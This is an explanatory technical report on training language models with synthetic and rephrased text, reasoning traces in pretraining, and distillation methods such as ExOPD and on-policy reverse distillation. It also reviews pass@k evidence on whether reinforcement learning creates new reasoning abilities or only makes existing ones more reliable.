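Text rewritten by an earlier model can be easier to learn from than the original. A student model may not learn a fact from one messy sentence, and repeating that sentence ten times may teach it only the wording. Several clean versions give it more chances to learn the fact.

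### Mixing synthetic and natural text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens each. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the synthetic text. Besides the two kinds of rephrasing, it wrote "textbooks" from scratch, using keywords and outlines from web pages to vary the topics. The main experiments compared natural web text, synthetic text, and mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. Kang and colleagues then measured each model's loss on human-written text from other sources.

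| Training data | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower range of words than web text, which may be one reason it worked better as a supplement than as a replacement.

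A 5- to 10-fold speed-up is a saving in cost. To see whether synthetic text might also raise the best result attainable, Kang and colleagues fitted the formula

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. If synthetic text only lowered B, a developer could match it by collecting more web text, but if it lowered E, no amount of web text would be enough. Every mixture had a lower estimated E than web text alone, and the mixture with one-third clear prose had the lowest.

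This is weak evidence about the frontier, because it extrapolates from small models to infinitely large ones. The web text was also unfiltered, so the experiments show that rephrasing improves on noisy text. Leading developers filter heavily and might gain less.

Small experiments can also rank training data in the wrong order. Microsoft AI compared one mixture rich in science and mathematics with another rich in code. The science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on science text at small scale, but the code-heavy one overtook it partway through a run of about 20 trillion tokens on a model with 23 billion active parameters. Microsoft AI suspects that the reversal was caused by two sources of high-quality but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the first mixture and 0.3% of the second. Rephrased text is similarly repetitive, so its benefits could also shrink at scale.

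### Does a better model write better pretraining data?

Rephrasing could be part of a loop that keeps improving if each generation of models rewrote text better than the last. Kang and colleagues tested whether larger models produce better rewrites by giving Llama 3 models of three sizes the same documents and instructions. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was consistently more useful to the student than text from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion model's question-and-answer rewrites were no better than the 8-billion model's, and its clear-prose rewrites were consistently worse. The students had only 1 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion tokens, so a larger student might still benefit from the 70-billion model's text.

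A 2026 successor also found that gains from rephrasing eventually stop growing as the writer model becomes more capable. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rephrasing can help when the writer and the student are the same size, at 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. That fits the explanation that rephrasing helps a student learn more from a document, even if the writer is no more capable than the student.

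Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, but in the megadocs experiments a student with 1.5 billion parameters gained more than one with 300 million. This may be because the megadocs students had only 200 million tokens of natural text, so the larger one would have run out of new things to learn sooner.

Developers can also train the model that writes the training text specifically for this job. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, in which a 1-billion-parameter model writes eight versions of each document and GRPO reinforces the better ones. The reward combines quality, faithfulness to the source, and "influence", the estimated effect of a training example on the student's performance. Influence counts three times as much as either of the others. Unlike plain rephrasing, this method uses information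 about what the student still needs to learn.

### Phi-4 and text written from scratch

When a model writes new material, it has no source document to keep it accurate. The best-known argument for training on such material comes from Microsoft's Phi series of small models. According to Kang and colleagues, the Phi-4 team argues that textbook-style data especially helps reasoning when a training run is so long that more web text adds little. The team also acknowledges that such data has limited factual grounding and may make a model more likely to invent facts.

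This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor textbook results above. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary human text, and a model could get worse at that while getting better at solving problems. Their textbooks also came from a much weaker model.

Microsoft claims that Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote much of its synthetic data, on some science and mathematics tests. If so, a student pretrained on a teacher's text can outscore the teacher, at least on reasoning problems, where curated exercises should help most. Phi-4 also learned from human-written text and went through its own post-training, so the teacher's text may not account for the whole lead. Beating GPT-4o also didn't advance the absolute frontier, because OpenAI had already released o1, which was much stronger at reasoning.

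### Reasoning data in pretraining

Reasoning traces include the checks and corrections that textbooks usually leave out. Developers have mostly added these traces after pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding them during pretraining helps. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, while reasoning data made up a fifth of the training tokens for the other three. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to all four.

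| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT on high-quality traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Small, high-quality set | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Large, varied set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The second column of scores is lower because it includes harder tests. The large set was NVIDIA's Nemotron collection of 336 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. The small one had 1.2 million long traces from strong teachers. Adding the small set to the large one didn't change scores right after pretraining but raised them by over 4 points after SFT.

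The researchers compare the last three models with a score of 26.62 for the first, but that score appears to be an average over several SFT datasets. The table instead uses 29.92, the score they report for the high-quality traces, so the advantage of early reasoning data is slightly smaller.

They then gave two of the models the same RL, and the gap remained:

| Benchmark | No reasoning data in pretraining | Both sets in pretraining |
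|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.29 | 45.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.04 | 33.96 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.16 | 32.43 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.10 | 72.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.16 | 31.69 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.92 | 56.66 |

The gains were large in mathematics and code. On GPQA Diamond, both models were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the comparison isn't evidence about expert-level science.

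Akter and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. To test this, they doubled the SFT for the model that had seen no reasoning data in pretraining. It reached 34.01, still below the weakest of the other three models. But the amounts of data were far from equal. The reasoning data in pretraining came to 200 billion tokens, while SFT used 4.8 million examples. If those were about as long as the examples DeepSeek made for R1, even the doubled SFT came to only about 50 billion tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a lot of reasoning data in pretraining helps more than a moderate amount of extra SFT, but not that the same data would help more if the model saw it earlier.

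The finding that variety matters more than quality in pretraining has a similar weakness. The 1.2 million high-quality examples would have to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition. The model must therefore have trained on them many times, and repetition could explain some of its lower score.

Adding reasoning during mid-training takes less compute than adding it during pretraining, because the developer doesn't have to repeat all of pretraining. *Thinking Mid-training*, from Meta, inserts SFT and RL on reasoning between pretraining and post-training. On five mathematics and science benchmarks, the full pipeline's average accuracy was 3.2 times that of a base model that went straight to RL. Some of that gain may come just from the additional training.

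### DeepSeek's changing practice

DeepSeek accidentally collected model-written text for V3-Base's pretraining, including answers from OpenAI's models. V3-Base may have learned some of its problem-solving from those answers, which makes it harder to tell how much of its reasoning R1-Zero developed through RL from human text alone.

For V4, DeepSeek-AI took more care to exclude such material, filtering out web pages that software had generated in bulk or from templates. This was meant to reduce the risk of model collapse (the loss of rare content and quality when models train repeatedly on unfiltered model output). In mid-training, however, it added "agentic data" to improve coding. The term normally means records of a model using tools over many steps, but DeepSeek doesn't say what produced its data.

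The two choices are compatible if the two kinds of data differ in how they are selected. A spam page has passed no test, and thousands of others may resemble it. With agent records, a developer can keep only those in which the program worked. These records also contain error messages and test results that a real computer produced, rather than a model's guesses at them.

The published scores don't show how much this helped. V4-Pro's base model scored higher than V3.2's on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems (76.8 to 62.8), but lower on BigCodeBench, another programming test (59.2 to 63.9). V4-Pro is also more than twice as large as V3.2 and has a new architecture, and either difference could have affected the scores.

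### Maini's test of OpenAI's models

OpenAI publishes little about its training data, so outsiders have to infer it from how the models behave. Pratyush Maini, whose earlier research on rephrasing was a starting point for Kang and colleagues, tried this in a 2025 post using the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. A model asked for it may produce a fish or horse emoji, then correct itself mid-answer. Such corrections are common in reasoning traces but odd in a model that is supposed to answer immediately.

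The *'knowledge distillation' directory* on the writer Gwern's website describes the post as benchmarking the rise of this kind of data in OpenAI's models from June 2023 to August 2025. Maini argues that the models' new habit of "thinking out loud" shows that their training data changed abruptly.

The behaviour is reasonable evidence that something in OpenAI's training had begun to encourage visible self-correction, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI put reasoning traces into pretraining, because later stages can have the same effect. R1-Zero used words such as "wait" far more often after RL, without any SFT on reasoning traces. An OpenAI developer has said that GPT-4.1 came from new mid-training and post-training on an older pretrained model, so a new model's habits needn't come from new pretraining data.

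OpenAI traced one such habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company explains that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour. An outsider who saw only the increase might have attributed it to new fantasy novels in the training data.

A more decisive test would compare the base models before post-training, but OpenAI doesn't release those for its recent chat models. Even if the base models showed self-correction, it could have come from web pages where people had posted other models' reasoning.

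### From one generation to the next

Putting traces into pretraining or mid-training can turn the result of one model's expensive RL into the next model's starting point. The SFT examples that DeepSeek used to train R1, for instance, had 0.03% as many tokens as V3-Base's pretraining data. Adding that many tokens to the next model's pretraining would take very little extra compute, and every specialist and smaller model built on the new base could benefit.

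A better starting point also makes the next round of RL more productive. If training on an earlier model's traces raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the share of 16-answer GRPO groups with at least one correct answer rises from about 15% to 81%. The model can then learn more during RL from problems its predecessor rarely solved.

A model can reach a high level without this head start. Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens without using any text from language models, and tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected. It then began RL without first training the model on any reasoning traces. After thousands of RL steps, the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft AI describes it as competitive with models of similar size, and with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks.

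Microsoft AI argues that abilities copied through distillation are quicker to acquire but less robust, which makes them a worse basis for long RL runs. The results by Akter and colleagues suggest otherwise, since their model with early reasoning data kept its lead through RL. But that RL was only a single pass through the data, too short to show which model would be stronger after a long run. Microsoft AI still used self-distillation to help sustain its long RL runs, so its model learned from earlier versions of itself once those versions could reason.

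## Can a student outperform the teachers it was distilled from?

Most of the students described so far matched their teachers or fell slightly short, and a few did a little better. DeepSeek's Dev3, for example, beat its teacher Dev2 by 4.1 points on AIME. The distillation step alone shouldn't produce such gains, because its loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher's probabilities exactly, and an exact copy would get the same score.

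Adding more teachers doesn't remove this ceiling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered a student that learns from k teachers, each answering an equal share of the same questions. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that teacher i gives answer y to question x, a perfect student learns the average:

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If a student only imitates a plain sample of its teachers' answers, its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. A student that beats its best teacher must therefore have done something else.

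### Errors that average out

Suppose three teachers answer three questions, and each gets a different one wrong.

| Question | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |

Each teacher scores 67%. A student that learns from all their answers gives the right answer a probability of two-thirds on every question. Sampling from those probabilities also gives an average score of 67%, but always taking the student's most probable answer gives 100%. Lowering the sampling temperature towards zero does this, so it works like a vote among the teachers.

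The vote helps only because the teachers make different mistakes. If all three gave the same wrong answer to question 3 and answered the other questions correctly, the student's most probable answer to question 3 would also be wrong, and the student would score 67% at any low temperature.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the text of human game records, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. The first network's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, the second's from players rated up to 1300, and the third's from players rated up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, above every player they had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of picking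 the best move, as measured by a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The third network did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who also blunders at random, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random blunders. They found that the stronger group's moves varied less, which fits this explanation. They say their result is evidence only of removing errors, not of new reasoning.

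The chess networks had an advantage over a student of another language model, because nobody could ask thousands of chess players to vote on every move. A developer can easily sample many answers from a teacher model and take the most common one. A student trained on those majority answers may beat the teacher's single answers, but its only gain over the teacher with voting is that it takes less compute to run.

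### Teachers with different strengths

Voting fails when most teachers share a misconception, but a student can still do well if the teachers who know a subject supply most of the examples about it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill selection and distinguish it from the averaging of errors. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of them and were wrong about the rest.

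A small language model trained on the output of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly, though each expert knew only a random 20% of the facts and made errors independently of the others. In the test of skill selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. The student's accuracy was nearly perfect with enough experts, but fell when they wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

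Developers use the same effect deliberately when they merge specialists by sending each problem to the teacher trained in that problem's domain. The merged student can be a better product because it beats every specialist on average across domains, even if it doesn't beat any specialist in that specialist's own domain.

A harder test is whether a student can answer questions that need knowledge from two teachers. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on separate facts, then asked it questions that required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. It got 34% right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%. The ByteDance study of merged models also found that combining skills was much harder than keeping them. Abreu and colleagues note that their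 framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Changing the answers before imitation

A developer can also improve on the teacher's answers before the student imitates them. Rejection sampling does this by removing wrong answers, and the benefit depends on how accurate the check is. In experiments on code, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) varied the share of accepted programs that were correct from 25% to 100%, and the student's gain on new tasks rose roughly in proportion. A strict check on 8 attempts per problem produced a better student than a looser check on 32. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has the model check its own candidate answers, so the extra information comes from computation instead of an outside test.

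In one case, a student outperformed its teacher after training on answers that no one had checked for correctness. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems and was then trained on those answers. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Trying many sampling temperatures on the original model had raised its score to only 43.5%.

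The improvement came from how Zhang and colleagues sampled the answers. They changed the temperature and discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so the student imitated an altered version of its teacher. At many points in a program only one token is correct, and discarding the unlikely ones removes most of the chances to make a mistake. At other points, such as the choice of an algorithm, several tokens could lead to a solution, and a higher temperature gives each of them a reasonable chance of being sampled. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single sampling setting on the original model can do both well, whereas training can build both changes into the model.

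In an extreme test, the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 2 without discarding any tokens. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code, yet training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, so correct answers can't explain much of the gain. The size of the effect is less certain, because gains on the other five models ranged from 2.1 to 7.5 points, and a separate search over settings for the 30-billion-parameter model reached at most 49.7%.

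### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

When a teacher is a copy of the student with further RL, the developer knows where the teacher started as well as where it ended up. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, used this in a method called ExOPD, which pushes the student further in the direction that RL moved the teacher. For each token the student writes, the training signal is:

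A = [log T − log S] + (λ − 1)[log T − log B]

T, S and B are the probabilities that the teacher, student and starting model assign to that token. When λ = 1, the second term disappears, leaving ordinary on-policy distillation.

Suppose that after finishing a calculation the starting model writes "wait", and goes on to check its work, with probability 0.2. RL has raised this to 0.4 in the teacher. Treat every other continuation as a single alternative, and set λ to 1.25:

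| Student's probability of "wait" | Ordinary signal for "wait" | ExOPD signal for "wait" | ExOPD signal for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.29 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| 0.46 | −0.14 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

In the first row, the ExOPD signal for "wait" is log(0.4/0.3) + 0.25 × log(0.4/0.2), or 0.29 + 0.17. Ordinary distillation stops raising the student's probability of "wait" at 0.40, but ExOPD keeps raising it to about 0.46. At that point the two options get equal signals, so their probabilities stop changing.

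One reason to expect ExOPD to help is that log(T/B) reflects what RL rewarded. When RL includes a KL penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to B × exp(r/β), where B is the starting model's probability for that answer and r is the reward. If T is the teacher's probability after this training, multiplying log(T/B) by λ gives the same target as running RL with a penalty of β/λ, so λ = 1.25 makes the penalty a fifth weaker. ExOPD needs no new verifier, but it reuses information that the teacher got from one.

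Yang and colleagues tested it on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They used GRPO to make a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist from it, then distilled them back into the original model, so student and teachers were the same size. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three coding benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
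| Specialist in each field | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary distillation, one teacher | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD, one teacher | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary distillation, both teachers merged | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD, both teachers merged | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Ordinary distillation reproduced the teachers almost exactly, which is consistent with the ceiling argument. ExOPD beat the teachers by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Another 100 steps of RL raised the mathematics teacher's score to only 46.9, so the teacher's short training doesn't fully explain the student's lead. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall.

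Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *ErrOPD* that the benefit can depend on how long the model's answers are allowed to be. When they distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, larger values of λ made answers longer. This lowered mathematics scores under the limit of about 16,000 tokens that Yang and colleagues had used, but raised them under a limit of about 32,000.

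Extrapolation also amplifies bad habits. Li and colleagues trained a teacher that ended lists one item early in about 19% of its outputs and a student that did so in 1.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's rate to roughly the teacher's. With extrapolation at λ = 1.4, the student made the mistake in nearly half its outputs. *REOPD* (2026) tries to avoid such problems by controlling extrapolation separately from ordinary imitation, because a token on which teacher and student disagree may be worth correcting but not exaggerating.

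### A stronger student with a weaker teacher

A student with a larger network than its teacher may have abilities that the teacher lacks. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied whether strong models could learn from the labels of weaker ones, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. The weak model stood in for people who may one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the strong students in that study and its successors often beat their supervisors, but usually gained only part of what better supervision would have given them. Later theoretical work attributes the gains partly to students correcting wrong labels, which is easier when they already represent the subject well. Simple fine-tuning can instead teach the student its supervisor's mistakes.

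Newer methods transfer only the change that RL made to the weak teacher's behaviour. One method, W2S-OPD, adds that change to the larger student's own starting probabilities and distils the result into the student. In tests by Park and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 49.2 on three tasks, compared with 44.0 for its 4-billion-parameter teachers. The student outperformed its teachers without a verifier in its own training, though it had twice as many parameters.

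Park and colleagues' on-policy reverse distillation uses a verifier. It scores the student's own attempts, and RL turns those scores into an update to the student's token scores. The method then uses the teacher to change the size of part of that update. Suppose RL moved the teacher along the first of two directions, and the student's update is (2, 1). The method increases the first part by half, giving (3, 1). An update of (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1), so the student moves away from the teacher faster when the verifier's scores favour that. An update of zero stays at zero. In practice, the boost for moving away from the teacher starts small and grows during training.

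Park and colleagues merged four 4-billion-parameter specialists into an 8-billion-parameter student. The tasks were logic and number puzzles, including Knights & Knaves, in which the model works out who is lying.

| Method | Knights & Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist teachers | 57.50 | 46.58 | 32.00 | 42.50 | 44.65 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 57.10 | 37.70 | 35.50 | 42.10 | 43.10 |
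| RL on all four tasks | 64.90 | 43.91 | 35.90 | 46.00 | 47.68 |
| RL plus ordinary distillation | 65.90 | 44.09 | 35.00 | 44.90 | 47.47 |
| On-policy reverse distillation | 80.70 | 59.68 | 39.70 | 55.00 | 58.77 |

The student averaged 14.12 points more than the specialists and 11.09 more than a student trained by RL without teachers. The second comparison is more informative because both students had the same network and the same verifier. The teachers therefore contributed a lot, but perhaps mainly by speeding up learning. Each student's score is an average of five measurements taken during training, so a method that improves early scores higher even if others later catch up. The teacher's adjustment also doesn't change the points at which the verifier has no further correction to make, so in theory it affects how the student learns more than what it finally learns.

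The size of the student mattered too. When Park and colleagues reversed the sizes, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher with smaller students, the method still beat RL and ordinary distillation, but its average of 41.49 was far below the teacher's 58.40. The method also needs the student to succeed sometimes. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter student rarely produced a valid answer, so the verifier gave it almost nothing to learn from. The student stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation, which doesn't need the verifier, reached 40.5%.

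### One attempt and many attempts

A student's score may rise because it can solve new problems, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared these two effects in ordinary on-policy distillation, with no reward for correct answers. The researchers distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into three smaller models, some answering directly and some reasoning at length first. They tested each student on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 or 48 attempts at each problem.

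| Student | Mode | Correct in one attempt, before and after | Solved in at least one of many attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Direct | 42.7% → 54.9% | 73.6% → 79.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Direct | 29.4% → 44.0% | 64.6% → 72.5% |
| 0.6 billion | Direct | 4.8% → 32.8% | 51.2% → 59.3% |
| 4 billion | Long reasoning | 53.2% → 65.1% | 76.8% → 85.5% |
| 1.7 billion | Long reasoning | 35.8% → 39.2% | 66.4% → 62.8% |
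| 0.6 billion | Long reasoning | 23.8% → 29.4% | 59.1% → 52.1% |

Single-attempt accuracy rose in every row but stayed below the same student's many-attempt score from before distillation. The many-attempt score changed less, and fell in two rows. At most an eighth of the single-attempt gain came from problems the student had never solved before training. Some of the losses came from unfinished answers, because after distillation the two smaller reasoning students often kept writing until they hit the length limit, sometimes long after the correct value had appeared in their work.

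The largest student, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, was an exception on AIME 2026, the hardest set. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 40% to 70%, or from 12 problems to 21. Because this student was the closest in size to its teacher, the general pattern may be weaker when student and teacher are the same size, as they usually are when developers merge specialists. The teacher was stronger than every student, so the experiment measures how students catch up, and none of them overtook it in single-attempt accuracy.

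The mathematics of on-policy distillation helps explain the pattern. Each student learns from text it writes, and the average push on a token is proportional to the student's probability of writing it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the teacher makes a certain choice 20% of the time and the student makes it 0.07% of the time. Reverse KL, the usual loss, initially pushes the student towards that choice about one-fiftieth as strongly as forward KL does.

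Li and colleagues confirmed the difference between forward and reverse KL by giving teachers errors that their students almost never made. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points and reverse KL by less than 0.05. In longer runs, some students picked up the error through reverse KL, so it delays the transfer of rare behaviour but doesn't always prevent it. The experiments tested only errors, and it is unknown whether useful but rare behaviour is equally slow to transfer. If it is, a developer who wants to teach a student something new would do better to start with text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's traces.

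A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as reweighting what the student already explores. In its experiments, the best teacher's reasoning was more advanced than the student's but still within the student's reach. That teacher was neither the strongest nor the easiest to imitate.

### Separating distillation from the added signal

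The cleanest estimate, from the same-size experiment by Yang and colleagues, is that imitation adds roughly nothing to a teacher's ability. After ordinary distillation from one teacher, the student scored 0.5 points above the teacher in mathematics and 0.4 below in code. ExOPD's further gain came from comparing the teacher with its starting model. The gain in the chess experiment came from lowering the temperature, and the gain in Apple's coding experiment came from changing how the model sampled its training answers. None of these three gains needed a new verifier, so a verifier isn't the only possible source of improvement.

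The largest lead over a teacher in these distillation experiments came from combining imitation with learning from a verifier. Park and colleagues' larger student scored 1.6 points below its specialists when it only imitated them, 3.0 above when it learned only from a verifier, and 14.1 above when it used both. The verifier allowed it to surpass the specialists, and their guidance made it learn much faster. It reached their level with 55% fewer updates than RL on all four tasks.

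All the language models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The students that beat their teachers were still far less capable than the best models of 2026. The results therefore show that a student can exceed its own teacher, but not how large the effect would be in a leading developer's models.

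## Does amplification find new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

The students with the largest lead over their teachers had also learned from a verifier. One view of this kind of learning is that RL and repeated sampling raise the probability of answers the base model could already produce. The other is that long training combines a model's skills into solutions the base model would practically never have reached. If the first view is right, the base model limits what training can achieve, and a developer needs a better one to go further. If the second is right, each round of the loop can raise the limit for the next.

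Researchers usually test the two views with pass@k. If RL only makes existing answers more reliable, a base model with enough attempts should solve every problem that its RL-trained version solves. Experiments limit the number of attempts, typically to between a hundred and a few thousand, because a model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any proof by chance.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

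The main evidence for the first view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME. The paper also tested models that write code and models that answer questions about images.

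The RL-trained models did better than their base models with a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, and the pattern was the same on the coding and image tests. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one RL run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell.

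Even on this view, RL has a lot left to gain. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and every resulting model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how well the base model predicted the RL-trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average value of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gives each token. On two AIME problems, the base model predicted the RL-trained model's solutions about as well as the more likely of its own. They conclude that RL introduced no new reasoning.

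But perplexity is an average, so a single decisive but unlikely step may barely change it. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token that the base model would choose once in 10,000 times, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

A later experiment suggests that a small number of such choices account for most of what RL adds. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO. The original base model then wrote solutions to 120 AIME problems, but the researchers inserted the RL model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of tokens.

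| How the solution was written | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own first choice at later disagreements | 14.7% |
| RL model's first choice at every disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

Both sides can use this result. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it already had most of the skills. But its first choice was usually not good enough at the points that decided the outcome. The mixture also kept more variety than the RL model, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model.

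### Problems with the pass@k evidence

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems a model has any chance of solving. It proposes measuring how many problems a model solves with at least a given level of reliability.

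*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, an RL-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024, where k is the number of attempts per problem.

RL can improve reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Those attempts are correct 90% of the time, and the rest are correct 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favors sound reasoning.

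Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also saw the crossover in coding, where a guess would rarely pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They checked its reliability by hand, but it may still have been more likely to accept reasoning in the RL-trained model's style.

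Separate error bars can't establish that two pass@k curves cross, because each point on a curve reuses the same attempts as its neighbours. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) counts a crossover only if the RL-trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, at the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model met the standard, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for running several tests. But some of the tests had little chance of detecting a real crossover, so this result doesn't show that the crossovers were false.

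The limit on answer length also affects whether a crossover appears. Yang compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. There was no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts and DeepScaleR on only 12%, so the limit had hidden part of the base model's ability.

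### ProRL and the problems that RL loses

The best-known argument that amplification finds new abilities is *ProRL* (short for "prolonged reinforcement learning"), by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025). According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier RL experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. *ProRL* reported that longer and more varied training produced new patterns of reasoning and enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. However, it also reported some loss in pass@k.

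Yang tested the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. It solved 72% in one attempt, compared with 60% for its base model, but with 128 attempts it solved 2.1 percentage points fewer than the base model. Yang's figures imply that, within 128 attempts, ProRL solved 11 problems that the base model didn't and failed to solve 33 that the base model did.

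Difficulty alone does not explain these losses. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the 33 lost problems, ProRL rarely hit its output limit, and more than half of its attempts at a typical lost problem gave the same wrong answer. For nine of them, Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and it still reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

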